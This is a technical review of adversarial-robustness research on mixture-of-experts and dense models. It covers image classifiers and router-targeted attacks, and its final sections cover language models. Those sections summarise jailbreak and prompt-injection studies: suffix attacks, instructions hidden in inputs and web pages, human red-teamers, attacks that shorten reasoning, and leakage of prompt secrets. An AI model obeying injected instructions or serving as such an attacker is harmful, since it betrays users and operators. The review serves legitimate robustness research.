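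By the same calculation, the extra computation could explain a larger share of AdvMoE's lead over the small dense network in other settings. It could account for the entire lead with DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, and for about 0.9 of the 2.1 points with ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The DenseNet estimate is very rough because it depends on the ratio of two rounded figures, 0.03 and 0.02.

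The computation counts are also a little odd. The dense ResNet-18s need about four times as much computation on TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, as on CIFAR-10, while the MoE needs five times as much. As a result, the MoE uses about 7% more computation than the small network on CIFAR-10 but 36% more on TinyImageNet, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Under PGD, the full dense network beats AdvMoE in three cases, all included in the last column. AdvMoE wins the other nine, including every test with the wide network. Its largest loss is on CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, by far the smallest network by operation count, where halving the width may leave too little of the network to process each image. But that can't fully explain the loss, because AdvMoE beats the same full dense network by 1.6 points on CIFAR-100.

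### Fewer and larger experts

Zhang, Cai and colleagues also varied the number and size of experts in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AdvMoE could beat the full dense network under PGD attack when each layer had fewer than eight experts and each expert contained 50% to 90% of the channels. It did much worse than the dense network with eight or more experts that each had less than half of the channels. Even large experts did worse when there were ten.

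They suggest two causes. A narrow expert may be too small to learn robust features, and having more possible pathways makes the routers harder to train. Both are plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish them from a third possible cause, that each expert is trained on fewer images.

All the experts in this design use channels from one fixed set, so once they cover it, more experts only recombine the same weights without adding parameters. With ten experts that each use 80% of the channels, any two share at least 60% of the layer, so the experts are very similar. The poor results with many experts are therefore weak evidence about an MoE in which every new expert adds its own weights.

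Another set of results raises doubts about whether stored parameters explain AdvMoE's lead at all. Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested WRN-28-10 with experts that each had 20% of the channels:

| Model | Share of channels run | Billion operations | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvMoE | 20% | 0.94 | 79.55% | 54.02% |
| Small dense | 20% | 0.21 | 79.93% | 49.59% |
| Small dense | 50% | 1.31 | 82.24% | 50.66% |
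| Full dense | 100% | 5.25 | 83.54% | 51.75% |

At equal width, computation is not matched, because the MoE uses more than four times as much as the dense network. But the MoE also beats the half-width dense network, which uses more computation than the MoE does. If these runs kept the default of two experts, no more than 40% of the channels could ever be used. Those channels would contain about 16% of the full network's weights, fewer than the half-width network stores.

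An MoE with fewer stored weights, less computation and lower clean accuracy would then be 3.4 points more robust. Either the routing and alternating training help for reasons unrelated to capacity, or PGD overstates the result. The second explanation is a serious possibility because, in the main experiment, the wide network's lead over the small dense one shrank by about two thirds under AutoAttack.

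The only transformer test used ImageNet and a version of DeiT-Tiny, a very small vision transformer, with experts added. AdvMoE raised robust accuracy from 44.63% under ordinary adversarial training to 45.93%, while clean accuracy and computation stayed practically the same. The test had no dense baseline and no AutoAttack result, so it shows only that the training method can carry over to a transformer.

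It's not clear why ordinary adversarial training fails so badly in these convolutional networks. The design may be part of the cause, because switching between two halves of a layer replaces nearly all the active channels at once. Pavlitska and colleagues used whole residual blocks as experts and got gains from ordinary adversarial training.

### Later tests of the method

Zhang, Xu and colleagues reran AdvMoE on CIFAR-10 with four complete ResNet-18s as experts, sending each image to one of them. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.17% with AdvMoE and 38.90% with ordinary TRADES training of the same mixture. That 5.3-point gain is close to the 4.7 points in the original ResNet-18 experiment. But this time clean accuracy was seven points lower than with TRADES (76.83% against 83.81%), so part of the gain may come from trading clean accuracy for robustness.

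The rerun has no dense baseline, so only a rough comparison is possible. The single dense ResNet-18 in the original study reached 44.72% under AutoAttack, slightly more than this mixture of four networks. The training differed in several ways, but the comparison shows no sign that the three idle networks helped.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also offer an explanation for the instability of ordinary adversarial training. In one of their runs, clean accuracy suddenly fell by more than 20 points and robust accuracy by more than 10. They attribute this to the router switching attacked images to an expert that had learned little about resisting attacks. Their remedy also trains the router's second choice, by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

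J(F(x + δ), y) + β · KL( f₂(x + δ), f₂(x) )

F is the whole mixture, f₂ is the expert with the second-highest router weight, and KL measures how much that expert's output changes under attack. If the router then switches to this expert, the image is less likely to be misclassified. The method reached 54.36% accuracy under AutoAttack, ten percentage points more than AdvMoE, with similar clean accuracy.

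Their measurements also give a reason to distrust small leads, even under AutoAttack. A mixture trained only on clean images kept 52.54% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 14.25% under AutoAttack. But when they used PGD to attack the experts alone and then gave the altered images to the whole mixture, its accuracy fell to 3.11%. The changes to those images stayed within the same limit, so the mixture's true robust accuracy was at most 3.11%, and AutoAttack had overestimated it by at least 11 points.

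They also tried PGD with gradients from a smooth blend of all the experts. This lowered the clean-trained mixture's accuracy from 52.54% to 46.02%, but barely affected the model trained with their method (69.09% to 68.96%). AutoAttack lowered both models' accuracy much further, so PGD with blended gradients is not an adequate substitute for it.

AdvMoE's advantage over dense networks has not been tested against attacks aimed separately at routers and experts. Wang and colleagues criticise the original study for using only general-purpose attacks. Their own method for training video classifiers attacks the router, the experts and the whole model in three separate steps each epoch. They report better robustness across several datasets and architectures, with over 60% less computation per video than dense models.

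## How many experts help, and whether routing is the cause

Pavlitska and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training made a ResNet-18 with experts more robust than a dense one on CIFAR-100. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* reports the opposite for the same base network and dataset, but the two designs route very different parts of the network. That study split the channels of the network's existing layers, whereas Pavlitska and colleagues used whole residual blocks as experts and placed them near the output. They also varied the number of experts from 1 to 32, which makes their study the nearest convolutional counterpart to the V-MoE experiment.

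### Experts in the last stage

The last stage of ResNet-18 has two residual blocks. Pavlitska and colleagues replaced one or both with several blocks of the same shape, called experts, and a small router that picks among them for each image. They trained the networks for 200 passes through the data, with and without seven-step PGD, and tested them against 20-step PGD and AutoPGD. They also tried ResNet-50 and used single convolutions as experts.

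The experts made little difference to robustness without adversarial training. Among adversarially trained networks, those with experts were more robust than the dense baseline under both attacks, usually with equal or slightly higher clean accuracy. The gains were larger in ResNet-50 than in ResNet-18, and steadier when the experts were whole blocks rather than single convolutions.

The position of the experts mattered more than the type of router or balancing loss. In ResNet-18, the best arrangement replaced only the last block, with four experts, only one of them active at a time. By the standard layer sizes, this network stores 25.4 million parameters instead of 11.2 million and uses almost no extra computation. It was more accurate than the dense network on both clean and attacked images, which is the study's best evidence that idle parameters can help. Replacing both blocks didn't consistently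 improve on this, and sometimes lowered clean accuracy.

Running two experts per block instead of one gave the best results overall, and running more than two added little. With experts in both blocks, the second active expert raises the network's total computation by about 24%, so a plain ResNet-18 no longer matches it in computation. A fairer baseline would have two experts per block and always run both, like the two-expert V-MoE.

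Some of the differences between settings are probably noise. Pavlitska and colleagues tried two balancing losses that, by their own derivation, differ only by a constant:

KL(P ‖ uniform) = ln N − H(P)

Here P gives each expert's average share of the router's weight, N is the number of experts, and H is the entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. The KL loss is the left-hand side, and the entropy loss is −H(P). They differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient and should train equally good networks. Yet the KL loss did better than the entropy loss under ordinary training and worse under adversarial training. Unless the two losses were weighted differently, these differences must be due to chance.

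### The effect of more experts

With adversarial training, robust accuracy rose with the number of experts up to eight, then fell, under both the entropy loss and the switch loss, the balancing loss that Fedus and colleagues introduced. Clean accuracy also dropped beyond eight experts. The paper isn't entirely consistent, since it elsewhere puts the turning point at 8 to 16 experts and reports that clean accuracy under the entropy loss declined steadily as experts were added.

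Pavlitska and colleagues report that their largest network, with 32 experts, has about 2.7 × 10⁷ parameters, about 23 times more than ResNet-18. These figures are inconsistent, because ResNet-18 has 1.1 × 10⁷ parameters. The exponent is evidently a misprint, since the standard layer sizes give 2.7 × 10⁸ with 32 experts in both blocks of the last stage. Experts in the last block alone would give 1.6 × 10⁸, so the series seems to have used the two-block arrangement, which did less well in the test of positions.

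Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that robustness falls beyond eight experts because each expert then trains on too little data. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. If the images are split evenly, each of 32 experts gets about 1,560, or 16 per class, while each of eight experts gets 6,250. This explanation is plausible for the entropy loss, which did spread the images across several experts.

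A shortage of data per expert doesn't explain the results with the switch loss, under which routing collapsed and a few experts received most of the images. Those experts would have had plenty of data however many others there were. The collapse also makes the rise up to eight experts hard to interpret, because experts that process hardly any images can't contribute much to the network's predictions. A data shortage is also unlikely to be why the V-MoE stopped improving at 16 experts on JFT-300M, where even 32 experts would each receive almost a billion image patches per pass through the dataset.

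Zhang, Xu and colleagues varied the number of experts over a much smaller range. Each expert was a complete ResNet-18, and only one ran on each image. They trained these mixtures with their own method, which also strengthens the router's second choice. The last column shows the share of correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images that were still labelled correctly under attack.

| Experts | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 50-step PGD | Share kept |
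|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.85% | 69.03% | 91.0% |
| 4 | 77.81% | 69.09% | 88.8% |
| 5 | 79.77% | 70.00% | 87.8% |

Going from three experts to five adds 3.9 points of clean accuracy but only 1.0 point of robust accuracy, so the extra experts improve the classifier without making its correct answers harder for an attack to change. Even the one-point gain is uncertain, because AutoAttack lowered this method's robust accuracy to about 54%, far below the PGD figures.

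### Single experts that beat the whole network

Pavlitska and colleagues tested what the router contributed by switching it off and sending every test image to the same expert. The resulting network is the same size as an ordinary ResNet-18 and uses the same amount of computation, however many experts it was trained with.

In networks trained with the switch loss and against PGD, some fixed experts were more robust than the full network. The best reached about 25% robust accuracy in the networks with 4 and 16 experts, and about 22% in the one with 32. They beat the dense baseline by up to 7.5 points, so the baseline was at roughly 17.5%. No such experts appeared in the networks with 2 and 8 experts, although the full network performed best with 8.

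If this result holds, an engineer could train a network with many experts, keep the most robust expert and delete the rest. The extra parameters would then help only during training. The law of robustness couldn't explain the gain, because it sets nearly the same floor for the remaining network as for an ordinary ResNet-18.

Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that the collapse made a few experts robust by concentrating adversarial training on them. But a dense network also trains a single path on all the images, so concentration alone doesn't explain a 7.5-point lead over it. It also doesn't explain why a fixed expert would beat the full network. If nearly all images go to one expert, the full network should score about the same as that expert. The experts that scored higher were therefore probably ones the router seldom chose, at least for attacked images.

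The attack may explain why those experts looked robust. Pavlitska and colleagues don't specify whether they computed a new attack for each fixed expert. If they reused images that PGD had altered to fool the full network, those images mainly targeted the experts in use, and other experts would look robust because the attack hadn't targeted them. Even with a poorly trained expert in the last block, the network could classify many images correctly, since much of the information bypasses the block.

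The benefit could also be real. The layers before the experts have to produce features that work with several different blocks, which might make those features more stable. That would be an advantage of training with extra parameters, but it should help the full network too, unless the router cancels it by choosing experts badly under attack.

Some of the best fixed expert's lead under attack may come from giving up accuracy on unaltered images. On those images, the learned router generally did better than any fixed expert, although the advantage was clear only with 32 experts. A dense network can likewise give up clean accuracy for robustness if its training loss puts more weight on stability. Picking the best expert after seeing the test results also inflates its score, but probably by only about a point, because a score near 20% on CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images has a standard error of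 0.4 points.

The baseline looks weak. A dense ResNet-18 in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* reached 27.23% accuracy on CIFAR-100 against 50 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Pavlitska and colleagues don't state their limit, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But if they used the customary 8/255, even their best fixed experts were less robust than a well-trained dense network of the same size.

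A better test would use separate validation images to choose the expert, run AutoAttack directly on that expert, and compare it with several dense networks trained for just as long.

### Why ordinary adversarial training gave conflicting results

The table compares the design in which ordinary adversarial training failed with two in which it worked. The shares of common weights come from the layer sizes.

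| | Channel experts | Residual-block experts | V-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | Half of a layer's channels | A whole residual block | A whole feed-forward block |
| Routed layers | Throughout the network | One or two, at the end | Every second layer |
| Active weights common to all inputs | Very few | 58% with one routed block | About 51% |
| Pre-training | None reported | None reported | About 300 million images |
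| Attack in training | 2-step PGD with TRADES | 7-step PGD | 10-step PGD |
| Strongest attack in testing | AutoAttack | AutoPGD | 40-step PGD |
| Result | Less robust than a small dense network | More robust than the dense network | More robust than the dense network |

The small size of the channel experts can't be the whole explanation. A dense ResNet-18 with half the channels, the same width as one pathway, reached 26.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ordinary adversarial training, while the version with experts reached 22.7%.

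Pre-training may make routing more stable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues saw sudden drops in accuracy with ResNet-18 experts trained from scratch, but milder fluctuations with pre-trained vision transformer experts. They attribute the difference to pre-training, though the architecture and dataset also changed. Pavlitska and colleagues report gains without mentioning pre-training, so the gains don't seem to require it.

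A more likely cause is how much of the network the router can replace. With experts only in the last block of ResNet-18, every image passes through the same earlier layers, and every training image helps make those layers robust. In the channel design, an attack that changes the expert in an early layer also changes the input to all the later layers and their routers. With two experts in each of ResNet-18's 17 main convolutions, there are 131,072 possible pathways, more than twice the number of training images. Pavlitska and colleagues got no consistent gain from a second routed block, which fits this explanation.

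The V-MoE routes in six layers, but it is less exposed to this problem. Much of the information bypasses its experts, and the other layers, including all the attention layers, use the same parameters for every image.

Differences in the attacks may also explain some of the disagreement. Training with seven or ten attack steps gives the routers stronger examples to learn from than training with two. In testing, a weak attack can miss harmful switches between experts, so it can easily overstate a network's robustness but is unlikely to understate it. The channel experts did worse than the small dense network even under AutoAttack. Neither Pavlitska and colleagues nor Puigcerver and colleagues report AutoAttack results for their adversarially trained networks, so the evidence for the failure is stronger than the evidence for the successes.

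### Combining experts for different attacks

*Robust CurveMoE*, by Xu Zhang and Ren Wang, uses a different training method that is meant to protect a network against attacks under three kinds of limit: l-infinity, l2 and l1 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes). Training against one kind often gives poor protection against another.

Zhang and Wang first train one network against l1 attacks and another against l-infinity attacks. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of these networks, they connect them by a curve:

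φ(t) = (1 − t)²·θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)·ω + t²·θ₂

Each value of t from 0 to 1 gives a complete network. Zhang and Wang train the bend ω so that networks all along the curve resist the three attacks. Then they pick four networks from the curve, the best on clean images and the best against each kind of attack, and use their weights for the four experts in each of three layers. All inputs share the remaining layers. Each routed layer runs one expert, so inference should need little more computation than in the dense network, although they report neither FLOPs nor parameter counts.

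They used AutoAttack to test a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and a small vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes. The main score, union accuracy, is the share of images the network labels correctly under all three attacks. On CIFAR-100, the mixture reached 18.23%, while ERMC, a method that takes a single network from a similar curve, reached 15.86%. On the ImageNet classes, the scores were 39.65% and 37.52%. Higher clean accuracy would account for about a third of the lead on CIFAR-100 and all of it on ImageNet.

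Zhang and Wang also increased the number of routed layers, which adds stored parameters with almost no extra computation per image. On CIFAR-100, going from three to five layers raised union accuracy from 18.23% to 19.45%, and seven layers gave 19.18%. But clean accuracy rose from 58.34% to 62.10% between three and five layers, which is enough to explain the whole gain in union accuracy. Adding routed layers also lets more of the network adapt, because fine-tuning changes only the experts and routers.

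The most informative test used an attack designed for this mixture. The attack stays within the l-infinity limit but steers the router towards the expert that specialises in l1 attacks and makes that expert misclassify the input. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 14.58% under this attack and 19.71% under ordinary l-infinity AutoAttack. On the ImageNet classes, it was 38.18% under this attack and 41.96% under AutoAttack.

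An image the mixture misclassifies under this attack can't count towards its true union accuracy, so that accuracy is at most 14.58% on CIFAR-100. This is below the 15.86% measured for ERMC, which has no router to attack. ERMC's true score may also be lower than its AutoAttack score, but the mixture's lead on this dataset is now in doubt. On ImageNet, the mixture's true score is at most 38.18%, so its lead over ERMC's measured score is at most 0.7 points.

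The gap between the two attacks grows when the experts are more specialised. By default, Zhang and Wang use only experts from networks whose worst accuracy across the three attacks is within 2 points of the best on the curve. When they relaxed this limit to 10 points on ImageNet, l-infinity accuracy rose from 41.96% to 47.53% under AutoAttack but fell from 38.18% to 15.67% under the targeted attack, so testing with AutoAttack alone would have made the far more vulnerable network look more robust.

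### Designs that run more than one network

In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) combine nine ResNet-18s. They first train one on clean images, four on FGSM attacks of random size, and four on PGD attacks with a random number of steps. They then train all nine together with a router that gives each network a weight. All nine run on every image, so the computation is about nine times that of one ResNet-18, or roughly that of a dense WRN-28-10.

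On CIFAR-10, the mixture kept 64.4% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with perturbations limited to 8/255, while a single ResNet-18 trained against PGD kept 58.3%. Meymani and Razavi-Far don't compare the mixture with a dense network that uses the same amount of computation, so its higher accuracy could come from computation, parameters or the more varied training.

Their attack also seems to have been weak. An ordinary ResNet-18 with no adversarial training kept 37% accuracy under it, although such networks usually fall to almost zero at this limit. The single PGD-trained network scored only 41.5% under one-step FGSM, well below its score under 50-step PGD, even though PGD should be the stronger attack and the FGSM limit was slightly smaller. Running PGD for 100 steps with three restarts hardly changed the mixture's score, but extra steps and restarts wouldn't fix a more basic fault in the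 attack, if there is one. Meymani and Razavi-Far report no AutoAttack results.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues combine two mixtures, one trained on clean images and one trained against attacks, by averaging their outputs:

F(x) = (1 − α)·F_clean(x) + α·F_robust(x)

Each mixture has four ResNet-18s, so the combined model stores eight and runs two. With α = 0.7 and joint training, it reached 92.29% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 54.55% under AutoAttack. The robust mixture alone reached 75.92% clean accuracy and 54.36% under AutoAttack, so adding the second mixture seems to raise clean accuracy by 16 points without reducing robustness.

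But an attack on only the clean-trained half lowered the combined model's accuracy to 45.55%. Its true robust accuracy can't be higher than that, which is nearly nine points below the AutoAttack score of the robust mixture alone. In the vision-transformer version for TinyImageNet, the same kind of attack left 28.82% accuracy, compared with 52.91% under AutoAttack on the whole model. The combined model uses twice the computation to get better clean accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it may well be less robust than its robust half.

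In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' tests of single mixtures, running a second expert doubled the experts' computation and raised robust accuracy under PGD by 0.9 points with ordinary adversarial training and by 1.0 point with their method. Pavlitska and colleagues also found a benefit from a second active expert, so at least part of the robustness of networks with two active experts could come from the extra computation.

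### Memory layers

Experiments with memory layers could test the effect of stored parameters without using whole networks as experts. *Memory Layers at Scale* builds on a design from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). The layer turns its input into a query, finds the k keys that match it best, and returns a weighted sum of the values stored under them. It builds each full key from two shorter ones to reduce the computation needed for the search. Two sets of 512 short keys give 262,144 full keys, but the layer compares the query with only the 1,024 short keys and then checks a small number of combinations.

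A small change to the input can replace one of the selected entries, just as it can replace a selected expert in top-k routing. An attack could exploit this, but each entry is a single list of numbers, so replacing one of many might change the output less than replacing an expert. The Engram module looks up entries by the last few tokens, so changing one word would change the entries it retrieves at several positions.

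There seem to be no published adversarial tests of memory layers or lookup tables. A suitable experiment would enlarge the table while keeping the number of fetched entries and the rest of the network fixed. With product keys, doubling the number of short keys in each set quadruples the number of stored values but only doubles the number of initial comparisons.

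## Language models built from sparse experts

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an invisible amount, but cannot change text this way. The attacker has to replace words, rephrase a passage or add new text, usually within a limit on the number of words or tokens. Changing a single word can also change the right answer, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, so researchers have to make sure the original label still fits the altered text.

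For a language model, robustness can mean stable predictions, as it does for image classifiers, or continued refusal of harmful requests when someone rewords them. A spam filter, for example, makes stable predictions if it still flags a message after someone has added a string of odd characters. The second meaning applies to chatbots. Refusal depends heavily on what the developers trained the model to decline, so a model without safety training may make very stable predictions and refuse nothing.

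### Early comparisons with dense models

*MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared sparse and dense language models on several kinds of reliability. Its adversarial tests measure how stable a model's predictions are when it decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a standard dataset, SNLI, and tested it on SNLI-hard, a version without the examples that a model can answer from superficial cues. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of SNLI and ANLI, a dataset that people wrote over three rounds to fool strong language models, and tested them on ANLI.

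The table shows three of the pairs, with the dense model first. The SNLI and SNLI-hard scores come from the models trained on SNLI alone.

| Dense model / MoE | Active parameters | SNLI | SNLI-hard | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base / Switch-base | 220 million / 220 million | 90.95% / 92.01% | 80.20% / 82.40% | 48.26% / 50.36% |
| Pythia-410M / MoLM-350M | 410 million / 350 million | 89.17% / 90.43% | 77.44% / 81.15% | 45.48% / 48.10% |
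| OpenLlama-3B / LlamaMoE-3B | 3 billion / 3 billion | 93.14% / 92.44% | 83.33% / 83.73% | 55.26% / 57.21% |

In every pair, the MoE did better on both difficult test sets. MoLM-350M also beat a dense Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters on both.

T5-base and Switch-base are the best match, with equal computation and the same pre-training data. Pythia and MoLM had similar training data, but MoLM also routes tokens among attention modules, so the two differ in more than their feed-forward blocks. OpenLlama-3B and LlamaMoE are poorly matched. LlamaMoE's experts come from dividing up LLaMA-2-7B, a dense model more than twice the size of OpenLlama-3B, and training the result further. LlamaMoE's lead could come from that starting point alone.

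Chen and colleagues argue that the MoEs' larger total parameter count can't be the only reason for their robustness, because they lead by more on the difficult sets than on ordinary text. This doesn't follow, since extra parameters might help most with difficult examples, and the difficult sets leave more room for improvement. Switch-base made 12% fewer errors than T5-base on SNLI and 11% fewer on SNLI-hard, so in the best-matched pair the MoE seems to be a better classifier in general. The evidence of greater robustness is stronger for MoLM-350M, which made 12% fewer errors than Pythia-410M on SNLI and 16% fewer on SNLI-hard.

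These test sets are also fixed. Nobody searched for changes that would fool the particular models in the table, so the scores measure accuracy on difficult text more than resistance to an attacker.

Comparing versions of LlamaMoE comes closer to separating the effect of parameters from that of computation. They all divide the same 7-billion-parameter model, so they should store about the same number of parameters. With four of 16 experts running instead of two, active parameters rose from 3 billion to 3.5 billion, and accuracy on ANLI rose from 57.21% to 60.14%. That gain is larger than LlamaMoE-3B's lead over OpenLlama-3B. The extra computation seems to have helped, although the two versions were also trained separately.

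Training settings can matter as much as the choice between a dense and a sparse model. Expert dropout randomly switches off part of each expert during training. When Chen and colleagues raised the dropout rate from 10% to 20% in Switch-base with a frozen router, accuracy on unfamiliar inference datasets rose from 49.43% to 52.15%. They also trained routers and experts alternately, a method taken from AdvMoE, but did not attack the training text. Accuracy on the main inference task fell from 84.82% to 82.56% in MoLM-350M and hardly changed in Switch-base.

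Chen and colleagues rewrote film reviews in other styles, such as Shakespearean English, to see how routing responds to altered text. In MoLM-350M, the choice of experts changed far more in the middle layers than in the first and last. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model handles unusual text by using different experts, but they didn't test whether the changes in routing helped.

### Perplexity on altered text

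Later experiments measured how well sparse models predict deliberately corrupted text. In *Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures*, Nguyen-Nhat, Teo and colleagues (2025) replaced random words in WikiText-103 with "AAA", the same kind of test used in the SmoothSMoE experiments. Their router, SymphonySMoE, adjusts each expert's score based on which experts it has tended to select together. The table gives test perplexity, where lower is better, with the ordinary router first and the new one second. GLaM and XMoE are two other MoE designs.

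| Design | Clean text | Altered text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-style, 16 experts, 2 active | 35.55 / 34.29 | 44.19 / 42.79 | 24% / 25% |
| GLaM, 16 experts, 2 active | 37.71 / 37.60 | 47.61 / 46.43 | 26% / 23% |
| XMoE, 16 experts, 2 active | 34.59 / 34.51 | 45.68 / 42.68 | 32% / 24% |
| Switch-style, 32 experts, 4 active | 32.71 / 32.01 | 45.72 / 40.07 | 40% / 25% |

In the first row, the new router only makes the model better at predicting text in general, much as SmoothSMoE did. For XMoE, however, perplexity on clean text is almost the same with both routers, but on altered text it is three points lower with the new one. Changing the router can therefore make a model less sensitive to altered text without making it much better on clean text.

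With the ordinary router, doubling the experts from 16 to 32 and the active experts from two to four improved perplexity on clean text but worsened it on altered text, from 44.19 to 45.72. The change increased both parameters and computation, so their effects can't be separated, and a single configuration may not be typical.

Every model in these experiments is an MoE, so the results can't show an advantage over dense language models. The replacements were random rather than adversarial, as in the SmoothSMoE test.

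### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have trained dense and sparse language models on the same data, matched their active or total parameters, and run the same strong attacks on both. Sun and colleagues matched total parameters but tested the models with random noise. Comparing released models is a poor substitute, even within one family, because developers often change the training data and safety tuning between releases.

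A controlled comparison is feasible, at least for small models. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares an MoE with 84.7 million parameters with two dense models on ordinary language modelling. One dense model matches the MoE's computation per token, and the other matches its total parameters. The MoE overtook the equal-computation model after about 10,000 training steps. The equal-parameter model reached a perplexity of 29.36, much better than any of the MoEs, but its feed-forward blocks used 93 times as much computation. Attacking three such models would show which dense model the MoE is closer to in robustness.

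Some indirect evidence suggests that total parameters matter more than active ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tests probes, small classifiers that here judge truth from a language model's internal activations. On the two MoEs that had related dense models for comparison, probes worked about as well as on dense models somewhat smaller than the MoE's total size. On a logarithmic scale, the size of these dense models was closer to the MoE's total parameter count than to its active count. One of these MoEs stores 34.7 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token.

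Idle parameters may therefore improve what a model represents, but this test did not include adversarial attacks on the text. Other differences between models also matter considerably. The three MoEs without dense relatives all use about 3 billion parameters per token, yet their probe errors ranged from 0.058 to 0.092, and the one with the most total parameters had the highest error.

### Larger dense language models

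Size alone does not reliably protect dense language models from attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* on two model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). Most of their tasks were classification, such as detecting spam or judging film reviews. The main attack used gradients to find ten tokens that made the model misclassify a text when added to its end. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so higher accuracy on unaltered texts couldn't by itself make a model look more robust.

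On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, model size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were just as mixed.

The pattern was clearer for refusals. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models more often resisted attacks meant to stop them from refusing requests. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which they think larger models learn from more efficiently.

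Their adversarial training experiments on classifiers support the same conclusion. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each round required more. Large models that started with an advantage kept it without widening it. Larger models did generalise better when the attack changed. After training against text added at the end of the input, they kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the text 90% of the way through. No model reliably resisted text added at the beginning.

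The study also compares how much computation the attacker and defender use. On the spam task, if the defender doubles the computation for adversarial training, the attacker can keep a 2% success rate with less than double the computation. The attacker's advantage shrinks as models grow. If the trend continues, very large models could take more computation to attack than to defend, but none of the models tested had reached that point.

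Part of a large model's protection comes from the computation needed to run it. Attacks on Qwen2.5 needed similar numbers of steps at every size, but each step used more computation on a larger model. Adding experts to an MoE without activating more of them wouldn't provide this protection, because the computation per query depends on active parameters. To make attacks require more computation, the extra experts would have to increase the number of steps needed.

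### More computation from the same parameters

Reasoning models allow the opposite experiment, which is to add computation without changing any parameters. They write out intermediate steps before answering, so an operator can increase computation by letting them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks.

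In one set of tasks, the models had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage where an attacker tried to make them answer wrongly. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for a given strength the success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where a web page contained misleading instructions. These tasks have clear rules, so it is easy to tell whether an attack worked.

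Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its safety policies at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between hardly differed. When Zaremba and colleagues reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Longer reasoning helped little when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker that could reword harmful requests usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the test than to the model, because many reworded requests no longer showed harmful intent, and answering them may not have broken the policy.

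Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning. Some prompts made o1-mini reason much less than usual, which left it more vulnerable, while o1-preview mostly resisted them. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had reasoned longest than in typical cases. The model seems to have got stuck in unproductive loops in those cases.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar gains in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters as the limit on reasoning rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the unrelated instructions hidden in its input at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. Its success at keeping secrets contained in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal of direct harmful requests hardly changed in any model.

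These gains assume that the attacker can't read the reasoning. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues also counted unsafe content in the intermediate steps, longer reasoning made every kind of result worse. In the hidden-instruction test, the score of a 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain this with a simple calculation. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that a text of L tokens does so is at least

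1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much it matters depends on the task. Leaking a password is a failure even if the final answer leaves it out, but a model that mentions a hidden instruction while deciding to ignore it may have done nothing wrong.

Reasoning is less effective against attacks on images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that attacked images fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning that Zaremba and colleagues show.

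McDonald, Lei and colleagues also tested a vision-language model built on gpt-oss 20B, which is an MoE. Its original image encoder was easy to fool. The experts did not make up for this, and longer reasoning added little robustness. After they trained the encoder on attacked images, longer reasoning made the model significantly more robust.

Longer reasoning, however, gives a model the chance to recheck its instructions and detect a conflict, which the extra arithmetic per token in a larger feed-forward block may not do. The gains from longer reasoning therefore don't show how much of a larger dense network's robustness comes from its extra FLOPs per token.

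### Refusal in sparse models

Chen and colleagues tested refusal separately from adversarial accuracy. They fine-tuned sparse and dense models on the same 50,000 general instructions, after removing any examples about safety, and then gave them harmful requests. The MoEs' answers were about as safe as those of dense models of similar size, and the only clear lead was in the smallest pair. When they added 500 examples of safe refusals to the training data, the MoEs improved more than the dense models. Using the same fine-tuning for every model removes one source of bias, but the models still differed in pre-training, and the harmful requests were direct and undisguised.

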